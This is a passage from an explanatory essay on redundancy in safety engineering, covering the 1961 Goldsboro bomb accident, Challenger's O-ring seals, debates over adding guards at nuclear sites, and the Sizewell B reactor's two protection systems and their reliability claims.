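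Bomb 2's parachute didn't open, so the bomb hit the ground before the timer could start the high-voltage battery. This accidental protection would have prevented a nuclear explosion even if the Arm/Safe Switch had been set to "arm". When the disposal team dug out the switch, it read "arm", and a representative of the Atomic Energy Commission and several colleagues wondered why the bomb hadn't gone off. Sandia examined the switch and found that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the inside, and that the contacts had never closed.

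### One low-voltage switch

In 1969 Parker Jones, a supervisor of nuclear safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo that became public in 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reports that Jones counted four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the breakup had defeated two others. Only the Arm/Safe Switch remained, which Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". Jones thought it credible that a breakup could short-circuit the arming wire and that the bomb could then have exploded. A disintegrating B-52 was also likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion", so Jones judged this bomb model not safe enough for airborne alert.

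The switch was vulnerable because any 28-volt source could run its motor, and the wire leading to it might be tens of feet long. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer said that switches of this kind had operated by accident in about thirty incidents. Another observed that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed and others that all but one switch had operated, both of which are accurate.

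People have disagreed ever since about how many safety devices the fall set off. *Brush with Catastrophe?* recounts the physicist Ralph Lapp's claim from the early 1960s that it set off five of six interlocks, and another physicist's doubt that either bomb could have exploded by accident. In *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, Hansen put the figure at three of four arming safety devices on one bomb.

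Maggelet (2013) makes the most detailed case against Jones, in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*. Maggelet points out that the Arm/Safe Switch would turn only after two crew members had supplied power at a particular voltage for long enough. In a longer passage quoted in the forum thread *Atom bomb nearly exploded over North Carolina in 1961*, Maggelet adds that the crew had to complete at least 19 checklist steps to arm and drop a bomb. Maggelet also counts three switches that kept current from the firing components of Bomb 1: the Arm/Safe Switch, the barometric switch and the high-voltage safing switch.

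That count is inconsistent with the wiring and the 1961 findings. Bickelman found the barometric switch's contacts closed, so it was no longer blocking anything. The high-voltage safing switch was still safe, but only because the current that would have operated it had to pass through the Arm/Safe Switch. If the Arm/Safe Switch had turned to "arm" before the bomb fell, the safing switch would have operated too. The safing switch was there to keep high voltage from the firing unit if a fire set off the high-voltage battery, and it was not a backup against a false arming signal.

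The 19 steps describe how a crew arms a bomb on purpose, but a short circuit could arm it without going through all of them. Maggelet is right, though, that a short would have had to deliver enough power for long enough, and nobody knows how likely that was. The claim that the bomb was one switch away from exploding describes how much protection was left, not how likely the switch was to fail.

### Devices that respond to the same fall

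The safety devices can be counted as three, four or six, depending on what is included, but it is more useful to group them by what they responded to. The arming rods, the barometric switch, the timer and the impact sensor all responded to a bomb leaving an aircraft and falling to the ground. They could distinguish a falling bomb from one in storage, but not a deliberate drop from an accidental one. Only the safing pins and the Arm/Safe Switch were meant to depend on a decision by the crew, and the aircraft's breakup removed the pins.

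The devices that detected a fall would have been a backup in other kinds of accident. If someone had sent the arming signal by mistake while the bomb sat on the ground, the bomb would still have lacked the long fall it needed to detonate. But these devices added no protection in a mid-air breakup, so multiplying their failure rates by the switch's would have greatly underestimated the risk of detonation.

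The first repair was a better switch, which the military had approved a year before the accident but hadn't yet fitted to these two bombs. When set to safe, it also kept the low-voltage battery from starting. Sandia's analysts recommended installing it as quickly as possible, and the military took unmodified bombs off deployment until they had the new switch.

A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying bombs with the new switch. The low-voltage battery in one of them started anyway. Investigators suspected that the impact had set off the pulse generator and that a short circuit had carried the pulse around the switch, so the switch couldn't have stopped it even if it had worked perfectly.

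### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

An October 1961 Sandia report, described by the National Security Archive (2022), already listed isolating the detonators from energy sources as a principle of safe design. In 1972 Sandia developed a complete approach, enhanced nuclear detonation safety, which began entering the stockpile in 1977. It rests on what Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, calls the three I's: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

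*Isolation* means putting a barrier around the components that can fire the bomb, so that stray electricity, such as from a short in the wiring outside, can't reach the detonators. But the barrier needs an entrance, because the bomb has to work when the crew want it to.

That entrance is a strong link, a rugged device that blocks power until it receives a particular signal. *Incompatibility* means that the signal is unlike anything an accident is expected to produce. A typical design uses a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, which allows

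2²⁴ = 16,777,216

different sequences. A wrong pulse locks the device. The steady 28 volts that could turn the old switch would therefore leave a strong link closed.

The chance of an accidental match isn't simply one in 17 million, because a damaged circuit doesn't produce random pulses. It might produce a steady signal or a regular alternation, so engineers choose an irregular sequence. They also have to make sure that no single fault could make equipment on the aircraft send the whole sequence. The sequence doesn't have to be secret, since its purpose is to distinguish an intended command from an electrical accident. Separate coded locks protect against thieves and saboteurs.

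*Inoperability* deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier or the strong link. A weak link is a part that the bomb needs to fire and that fails early, such as a capacitor that stops holding a charge when hot. Suppose the weak link fails at 200°C and the strong link keeps blocking power up to 500°C. If a fire heats them together, the bomb loses its ability to fire well before the strong link can let power through. Designers place the two close together because a fire that heated only the strong link could make it fail first.

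| Part | Its job | The failure it covers | Why it should work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Keep electricity away from the firing components | Short circuits, static and lightning outside | Its walls leave no path for the current |
| Strong link | Admit power only after the right signal | Stray power on the arming wires | Ordinary electrical faults don't produce the sequence |
| Weak link | Disable the bomb | Heat that would eventually destroy the barrier or strong link | Its materials fail at a lower temperature |

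The barrier and the strong link are both necessary, because electricity could bypass the strong link through a hole in the barrier. The weak link backs up both in a fire, but it doesn't help if the right signal reaches an undamaged bomb by mistake.

Designers can also put two strong links in series, one that responds to the crew and one that responds to a sensor that detects the motion of a real launch or drop. Such sensors protect well against mistakes on the ground. In an accident like Goldsboro, however, a falling bomb might satisfy the sensor, leaving only the strong link that responds to the crew. The new design could then have the same number of working barriers as the old one, but a short circuit would be much less likely to defeat the one that remained.

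### Making the safety claim testable

The new approach also changed what engineers had to prove. In the mid-1970s, a formal review of the older stockpile found that nobody could predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation in some accident environments. According to the National Security Archive, the reviewers couldn't even show analytically how unsafe a weapon was. To show defense officials the problem, Sandia staff burned and crushed weapon parts and mounted them on a board. The officials took this "Burned-Board Briefing" as a challenge to their management and reacted angrily.

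With a strong link and a weak link, engineers don't have to predict which wires will touch in a burning aircraft. They can heat samples of both links to check which fails first, and expose a strong link to many kinds of electrical signal to see whether it stays locked. If a test fails, they know which claim is wrong. The older argument from "four separate control mechanisms" couldn't be tested this way because it left out which accident each mechanism was supposed to survive.

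Replacing the old weapons took much longer. Senior officials reasoned that because no accidental detonation had ever happened, they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. Around 1990, only about half of the weapons had the new system. The record of no accidental detonations was weak evidence that the old weapons were safe, because it included Goldsboro.

### Accidents that nobody tested

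The new design still depends on assumptions about accidents. Breaking Defense (2013) quotes a report that found computer models can hardly verify the US safety standard for every case, because the possible abnormal conditions combine in endless ways. For example, a crash might tear open the barrier before a fire reaches the weak link. For a while, stray current could then reach firing components that still worked. Heating the links in a furnace wouldn't reveal this, because the danger comes from the order in which the parts fail.

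William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety and control at Sandia for some thirty years, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". This is a fair criticism of any claim to have proved a particular failure rate. It is a weaker objection to the design, because engineers facing an unfamiliar accident are still better off with parts whose behavior in heat they have measured.

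Leveson, who had earlier worked with Knight to test separately written programs, calls the three I's "brilliant" and credits their success partly to simple mechanical devices. But Leveson argues that most safety analysis still treats accidents as chains of component failures, even though many now come from interactions between components that are working correctly.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Deploying the spacecraft's legs during descent produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. Following its requirements, the software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early. A second leg sensor of the same kind might not have saved the spacecraft, because it could have produced the same signal. Goldsboro also fits the argument. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally, and the generator, battery and timer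 in Bomb 1 brought it closer to exploding by working as designed.

Leveson would therefore begin with the hazard, such as an accidental detonation, and state the constraints that the whole system must enforce to prevent it. Engineers then look for ways equipment, people and organizations could violate those constraints, and make each part of the system responsible for enforcing some of them. They also need feedback on whether the controls work. Redundancy is still an available control, as are barriers and interlocks, but engineers choose it to deal with a particular way a constraint could be violated.

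For the Goldsboro bombs, one constraint could be that no firing energy reaches the detonators unless the crew have decided to use the weapon. An engineer would then have to identify what else could pull the lanyard or power the arming wire, with or without a component failure. The analysis would also cover the decision to keep bombers in the air with bombs awaiting a safety modification. Another barometric switch would not help enforce the constraint, because a deliberate drop and an accidental fall can produce the same change in pressure.

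Analysts can still overlook an interaction, and Leveson acknowledges that engineers can't anticipate everything a complex system might do. Leveson therefore also wants them to remove unnecessary complexity, even if the system then does less. For nuclear command and control, this would mean using as little software as possible and excluding AI, because Leveson sees no way for engineers to show in the foreseeable future that AI is trustworthy enough.

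## Challenger's second seal and the effect of backups on people

The two rubber seals in each joint of the space shuttle's booster rockets had to withstand the same pressure and cold, just as several of the devices in the Goldsboro bombs responded to the same fall. On January 28, 1986, both seals in one joint of Challenger's right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA engineers had doubted the second seal since the late 1970s. NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had kept treating it as a backup anyway.

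### How the joint worked

Workers at the launch site stacked four steel segments to make each booster. The lower edge of one segment, the tang, slid into a slot called the clevis around the top of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap between the tang and the clevis's inner wall. When the motor lit, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. If gas got past that ring, it was supposed to push the secondary ring into place in the same way. A layer of putty protected both rings from the heat.

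Thiokol based its design on the Titan III rocket, which had one ring in each joint. To fit a second ring, Thiokol lengthened the tang, which made it more likely to bend under pressure. The backup therefore made the joint more prone to the movement that later threatened both seals.

Thiokol first proposed two different kinds of seal, partly because they would respond differently when workers put the joint together. With NASA's agreement, it replaced them with two seals of the same kind. The original arrangement needed tapered pins that might have popped out at ignition, and the new joint was much easier to assemble, but the change made the design less diverse.

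In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had expected the pressure to close the gap in the joint, but it opened the gap by as much as 0.052 inches. Thiokol didn't think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In a 1979 memo he wrote for a superior to sign, Ray warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the tang completely.

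### Pressure, cold and timing

For Challenger's last flight, the Commission estimated that the gap widened by up to 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary ring in the first 0.6 seconds after ignition. To keep the joint sealed, the squeezed rings had to spring back fast enough to follow the metal. The coldest part of the joint was about 28°F (−2°C), and a ring at 30°F is a fifth as responsive as one at 75°F. The Commission concluded that the rings probably didn't follow the opening gap. Rainwater may also have frozen in the joint, and tests showed that ice there could stop the secondary ring from sealing. Smoke came out of the joint 0.7 seconds after ignition, and a flame was visible by 58 seconds.

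In August 1985 Thiokol had told Marshall that the secondary ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, was less likely to seal from then until 0.33 seconds, and had only a slight chance of sealing after that. So the secondary ring was a good backup only if the primary ring failed almost immediately. Cold made the primary ring slower to seal, so it was more likely to fail after the secondary ring had stopped being useful. Nobody had measured the relevant figure, which was the chance that the secondary ring would fail given that the primary ring had failed in a cold joint.

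### How NASA classified the joint

In 1980 a committee reviewing the shuttle before its first flight recommended a pressure test with one of the rings removed. This ablation could have shown how much protection one ring gave by itself. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough.

The committee also wrote that, according to a telephone conversation, the second ring was mainly for testing the first and redundancy wasn't a requirement. (Technicians checked for leaks by pumping gas into the space between the rings.) George Hardy, who had managed the booster project at Marshall, later testified that this idea was "totally foreign to me", because the design requirements did call for redundancy.

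That November, NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. The 1 meant its failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA wrote that it couldn't verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring no longer worked beyond that point, and on December 17, 1982, they removed the R.

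NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. NASA approved one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next flight. Two officials told the Commission's investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied that the two were connected.

The written case for keeping the joint was that one ring was enough, partly because the Titan had flown successfully with one. But the Titan's tightly fitting insulation was meant to take most of the pressure before it reached the ring, while the shuttle's rings were meant to take that pressure themselves, with only putty in front of them.

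Many of the people involved still believed the backup would work. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, testified that he had expected two working seals unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case for flying on one ring, told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R."

Lunney's view was not absurd, since a backup that works most of the time can still reduce risk. But neither the revised classification nor the waiver mentioned the belief that the joint would have two working seals in most cases. The analysis behind that belief considered only the dimensions of the metal parts and left out how temperature affected the rubber.

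### Accepting damage to the primary ring

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. They found more damage in 1984. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Thiokol also told Marshall that the secondary ring was an adequate backup.

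The leak check that the second ring made possible probably contributed to the damage. The putty could hide a leaking primary ring, so technicians raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the primary ring. These joints had problems on 14% of the seven flights tested at 50 pounds and on 56% of the fifteen tested at 200. The holes also helped by letting pressure reach the ring quickly and push it into place.

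In January 1985 a shuttle launched with the joints between its booster segments at 53°F, the coldest so far. Soot got past two of the primary rings sealing those joints, and for the first time heat affected a secondary ring. At the headquarters review before the next flight, the damage was judged acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy". NASA had officially stopped counting the joint as redundant more than two years earlier.

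On a flight that April, a primary ring in the joint between the booster and its nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the predicted maximum. The secondary ring held, as Thiokol expected it to in that joint. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July that if the same thing happened in a joint between booster segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the secondary ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of the failure, then waived it for every flight that followed.

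The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the rings below 53°F. According to the Commission, Boisjoly feared that cold would slow the primary ring until the secondary ring could no longer take over. Mulloy answered with the 1982 argument for flying on one ring. Hardy replied that the secondary ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the primary one. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

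Mulloy's argument depended on the primary ring working, which the engineers doubted. Hardy's depended on the secondary ring sealing in time, but the cold affected that ring too. Someone who heard both arguments might think the joint was safe for two separate reasons, although both assumed that cold rubber would respond quickly enough.

The joint had a physical fault, since pressure and cold could defeat both rings together. The reasoning for flying it was also flawed, because belief in a backup let people accept damage to the primary ring before they understood it. Even an independent backup could have had that effect, by giving managers a better reason to keep flying while the cause remained unexplained.

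The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed before the accident. The managers also missed a pattern in their own records because, on the evening before the launch, they compared temperatures only for flights with damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and seemed to show no trend. If the managers had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300.

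### Vaughan's explanation

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but had neither told senior shuttle officials nor acted promptly to reduce the risk. The Commission thought NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time".

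The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In Vaughan's account, the booster engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time they found unexpected damage, they analyzed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. That decision became the standard for judging the next case, so damage that would once have alarmed them came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and it can happen without anyone knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

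The Commission's evidence partly supports Vaughan. Boisjoly testified that the secondary ring's ability to seal in the first 0.17 seconds had been "my comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions. The official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the booster as probably one of the least worrisome parts of the program.

But some people recognized the danger and couldn't get others to act. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told colleagues in 1985 that the company shouldn't ship any more motors until it fixed the joint. That December another Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, asked for the problem to be marked closed while engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

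Vaughan better explains how so many capable people came to accept the damage, and the Commission better explains why the warnings didn't reach the people who could have stopped the launch. If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers would not have been enough, because conscientious people following the same procedures could have made the same decisions.

### Sagan's three mechanisms

A backup can also be a person. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of three ways that adding guards could make the sites less secure.

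An extra component can introduce a common-mode error, a fault that defeats all the other components. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers.

For example, suppose each guard misses an intruder one time in ten, independently, and one guard in a thousand is a traitor who can defeat the whole force. With *n* guards, the chance of failure is roughly

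0.1^*n* + 0.001*n*

The failure rate is about 1.2% with two guards and 0.4% with three. A fourth guard raises it very slightly, and with ten guards it is back up to 1%. In this model, unlike the beta-factor model, every new guard adds another possible shared cause, so the rate eventually rises instead of leveling off.

*Social shirking.* People may try less hard when they know others are responsible for the same job. Psychologists have found that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, partly because each sees the others doing nothing and concludes that nothing is wrong. A guard who hears a noise may assume a colleague will check it.

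People who feel well protected may take more risks, an effect called overcompensation. For example, the managers of a heavily guarded site might decide to store more dangerous material there. Shuttle managers made a similar mistake when they accepted damage to Challenger's primary rings because they were relying on a backup that gave less protection than they assumed.

### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

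Real attacks on guarded nuclear sites are too rare to show how strong these effects are, so Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built them into a computer simulation. The simulated sites start with too few guards, and officials notice the shortage after a delay and hire more. When the simulation includes none of Sagan's mechanisms, security rises to the level officials want.

In the 2007 conference version, Ghaffarzadegan modeled common-mode error by assuming that managers could properly supervise only ten guards. As the force outgrew its supervision, more infiltrators got in. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target. Officials responded by hiring more guards, which made the problem worse. When managers increased supervision along with the number of guards, hiring more guards no longer backfired in this way.

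Security still reached the target despite social shirking, but the system became inefficient. Each guard was 70% as effective once the force was 1.2 times its normal size, and 55% as effective once it had doubled. On those assumptions, it takes about 17 guards to do the work of ten fully effective ones. Combined with common-mode error, shirking made the backfire worse, because officials had to hire more guards and so let in more infiltrators.

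The finding that shirking alone doesn't cause a backfire holds only if officials keep hiring. By the same figures, an official who goes from ten guards to twelve and stops there ends up with less security, because each guard is now only 70% as effective and the force's combined strength falls from 10 to 8.4.

Officials who felt safe opened more risky facilities, then hired more guards to protect them. Security stayed near the target, so this overcompensation did not make the system backfire by itself. Over a longer period, however, this growth meant that infiltration could easily undermine the system, even when the attackers started out weak.

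The result also arises partly because the model measures security as the strength of the guard force divided by the strength that the facilities need. If the number of facilities and the strength of the guard force both double, this ratio stays the same, but an attack could cause a disaster in twice as many places. Overcompensation can therefore increase the total danger without lowering security as the model defines it.

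### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards are not like independent machine parts, and added to his worries. A site that expands its guard force in a hurry may make its existing guards work longer hours, or cut back on training and background checks. Interviews suggested that both had happened at some American nuclear plants after 2001.

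But Bunn argued that this shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Adding more may still improve security, and Sagan had not recommended against it. More guards might also make each one more effective. Some guards had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight.

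A larger force can also protect itself better against traitors. It has enough people to require two guards for every critical task. A single traitor among five guards could be disastrous if three attackers arrived, but one among twenty probably wouldn't change the result. The earlier calculation, in which one traitor defeats a force of any size, would then be too pessimistic.

Bunn also showed how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on the numbers. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with models in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If the guards act independently and any one of them can stop an attack, the chance that the force succeeds is as follows:

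| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

In Sagan's version, six guards are useless. Bunn found this implausible because people with experience of protecting such sites employ large numbers of guards all over the world. This practice is fair evidence that six guards provide some protection, but weaker evidence that sites have the right number, since officials also want to be seen to respond after an attack.

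A guard force's effectiveness also depends on the number of attackers. A force that easily defeats three may lose to ten, so additional guards may be essential against a large attack even if they hardly matter against a small one.

Bunn suggested settling the question with data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already use to test their security. Attackers and guards carry weapons like those in laser tag. Researchers could compare guard forces of different sizes, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less. Bunn wanted independent teams to design the tests, because guards might dismiss the idea that they shirk.

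### Faults that layers hide

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pointed out that layers of protection can also hide faults from the people operating a system. When one safeguard fails but another works, nothing visible happens, so the operators may not realize that anything needs repair. If their own mistake caused the fault, they don't learn from it.

Hidden faults also accumulate. Suppose either of two independent safeguards is enough to prevent an accident, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If operators find and repair every fault at the end of the month, the chance that both safeguards are broken at once at some point in a year is about 0.12%. If nobody notices a fault all year, the chance is about 1.3%, roughly eleven times as high. The safeguards are just as reliable in both cases, but in the second a failed one stays broken, which leaves more time for the other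 to fail. Operators can prevent this by testing each safeguard separately and investigating every failure, even if another safeguard prevented any harm. The same applies to AI companies that rely on several safeguards.

The nozzle joint that failed in April 1985 shows how hard such a fault can be to find. Technicians had checked the joint for leaks before launch, but Mulloy testified that at the test pressure then in use, the putty could hide a primary ring that wasn't sealing. During the flight, the secondary ring held and the mission continued. Thiokol discovered the failure only when it took the recovered booster apart on June 25, eight weeks after the launch and after another shuttle had flown.

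## Sizewell B: two reactor shutdown systems and two lines of argument

The two seals in Challenger's booster joints were made of the same material, and the same cold slowed both. The designers of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, tried to avoid that kind of shared weakness by giving its reactor two protection systems built with different technologies. The primary system runs on software, while the secondary system is hardwired, meaning it uses fixed circuits instead. Either can shut down the reactor on its own.

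### Why the second system isn't a copy

Both systems compare plant measurements with set limits and act when a measurement goes outside them. Each system has four channels and acts when any two of them signal it to (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). A single channel therefore can't prevent a shutdown by failing or cause one by giving a false alarm.

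This works well against random faults. Suppose each channel fails to respond one time in a hundred, independently of the others. The system fails only if at least three of the four do, which has a probability of

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

But if all four channels run the same program, one mistake in it can defeat them all, and a second copy of the whole system would contain the same mistake. In *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) report that common-mode failures, rather than random ones, limited the reliability claimed for both systems.

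A hardwired system has no program to get wrong, and its simplicity makes it easier to check. A second program written by another team could have failed on the same inputs as the first, as separately written programs often do.

The simpler system also covers fewer faults. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). So for the rarest faults, the reactor has only the primary system. That can still be a sensible design. Suppose a common fault happens once a year, and both systems fail together on one demand in ten million. The reactor then goes unprotected once in ten million years. For a fault that happens once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone achieves the same rate even if it fails one time in a thousand.

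### Moving a factor of ten between the systems

The safety case, the structured argument that the station was safe enough to run, allowed the two systems to fail together at most once in ten million demands. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives the failure rates claimed for each system before and after the regulators' review.

| | Primary (software) | Secondary (hardwired) | Both, if independent |
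|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Revised claim | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The argument over the software was partly public. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the industry's regulator, refused to let the primary system's software operate until the station's owner had made an acceptable case for it. The British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter suggesting how to reassure the society's members. Hansard (1993) reports that the inspectorate saw no safety issues in the letter that it wasn't already dealing with.

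The experts had evidence about how the programmers had worked, and results from tests and analysis of the finished code. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the experts couldn't agree that this evidence was strong enough to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The reviewers then went back over the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the secondary system.

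The revised figures may be sound, although it looks suspicious that the hardwired system was judged ten times better just when the safety case needed it to be. Evidence about simple hardware is easier to assess, and Littlewood, who criticizes the reasoning, calls the regulators honest and extremely competent. Later tests also supported the revised figure for the software. Engineers can test a claim of one failure in a thousand demands, because a system that fails that often has only a 1% chance of getting through about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure. The same test would need about 46,000 demands for a claim of 1 in 10,000, and about 46 million for a claim of 1 in ten million.

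By 2007 nobody had reported a software failure in operation. That is weaker evidence than the tests, because a reactor rarely needs its protection system. Even a system that failed once in a hundred demands would get through its first fifty without a failure about 60% of the time.

Littlewood also asks how confident the regulators were in the figure they accepted. They seemed to reason that they had some confidence in 1 in 10,000, so they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has doubt *x* that the failure rate is at or below *y*, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand can be as high as

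*x* + *y* − *xy*

An expert who is 99% confident in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can therefore guarantee only about 1 in 100. To guarantee 1 in 1,000, an expert who believes the rate is 1 in 10,000 has to be about 99.91% confident. This calculation is very pessimistic because it assumes that if the expert is wrong, the program fails every time, and few programs that pass extensive checks do. But it shows that claiming a worse figure than the evidence suggests isn't automatically cautious, because the remaining doubt can matter more than the figure.

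### Caps on claimed reliability

The inspectorate's successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), limits how much reliability an operator can claim from redundant equipment. Under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020), a claim that allows for common-cause failure should generally be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data could support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000, although an operator with exceptionally good data can argue for a better figure.

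*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for inspectors, treats 1 in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system. Sizewell B's experts couldn't agree to accept this figure, which is about 25 times higher than the 4 in a million calculated above for four independent channels. Adding more copies can't lower the justifiable figure below this limit, just as it can't reduce the shared-cause term in the beta-factor model.

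An operator who needs a lower failure rate has to provide at least two independent safety measures. If several different systems perform one of the most important safety functions and any of them uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine many small claims. Three minor computer systems that each fail 30% of the time would all fail together only 2.7% of the time if their failures were independent. ONR wants operators to claim a combined failure rate no lower than about 10% for such systems, because common software faults are hard to rule out. The same rule would raise the estimated failure rate of Turchin's thirty containment measures from 4% to at least 10%.

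Under the cap, operators still have to assume independence, but between two different technologies, which is easier to defend than independence between copies. Sizewell B's figure of 1 in ten million still comes from multiplying two failure rates. If one in a hundred of the primary system's failures also disabled the secondary, both would fail about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times as often as claimed. This could happen, for example, if engineers gave both systems the same wrong temperature limit. When British regulators reviewed a later reactor design, the UK EPR, they asked for evidence that an added backup differed from the computer-based systems. They also asked the designers to justify the failure rates both separately and in combination.

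ONR is now rewriting its principles. The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps the reasoning behind the cap in its principle on common-cause failure but gives no number. Public consultation closed in September, and ONR expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

### Production and independent checking

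Regulators needed a way to judge the software before the station opened, when nobody could measure its reliability directly. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) describes a "special case procedure" that the inspectorate developed for this. ONR still uses a procedure of this kind, with two lines of argument that engineers call legs.

One leg is *production excellence*, in which the developers show that they followed good standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The other is *independent confidence-building*, in which people who don't work for the supplier examine the finished program, the development process and the tests. A check of the finished program may find mistakes made despite a good process, but it can also miss a rare fault that a careful process would have prevented.

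At Sizewell B, the independent evidence included static analysis, which examines code without running it. Ward (1993) describes this work in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* and cites two engineers at the station's owner, who presented a method for showing that the program in the memory chips matched the source code. Both checks are necessary, because even a perfect analysis of the source code provides no evidence about the reactor if its chips contain a different program.

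The legs also affect each other. If independent checkers find many faults, ONR doubts the production process too, because a good process should have left few faults to find. The developers then have to compensate for that particular weakness, which they can't do with more evidence of good management alone.

Operators also have to keep the argument up to date. When ONR (2025) examined the owner's latest periodic safety review of Sizewell B, it judged all the engineering assessments adequate but found that the owner hadn't reviewed parts of the safety case thoroughly enough.

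### When two arguments share an assumption

In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) ask how much confidence a second argument adds. Each argument combines evidence with assumptions. For example, engineers might prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, but the proof supports a safety claim only if the specification describes what the plant needs.

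Suppose engineers have two such proofs, and each has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. To be cautious, treat the claim as false if both proofs rest on false assumptions. If the assumptions are independent, the remaining doubt is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

so confidence rises from 90% to 99%. If both proofs depend on the same assumption, they fail together, the doubt stays at 10% and the second proof adds nothing.

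Proofs that share only some of their assumptions fall in between, like safeguards that share some of their failures. If half of each proof's 10% doubt comes from a shared assumption, the combined doubt is about 5%. The engineers would do better to check that assumption than to add a third proof that also relies on it.

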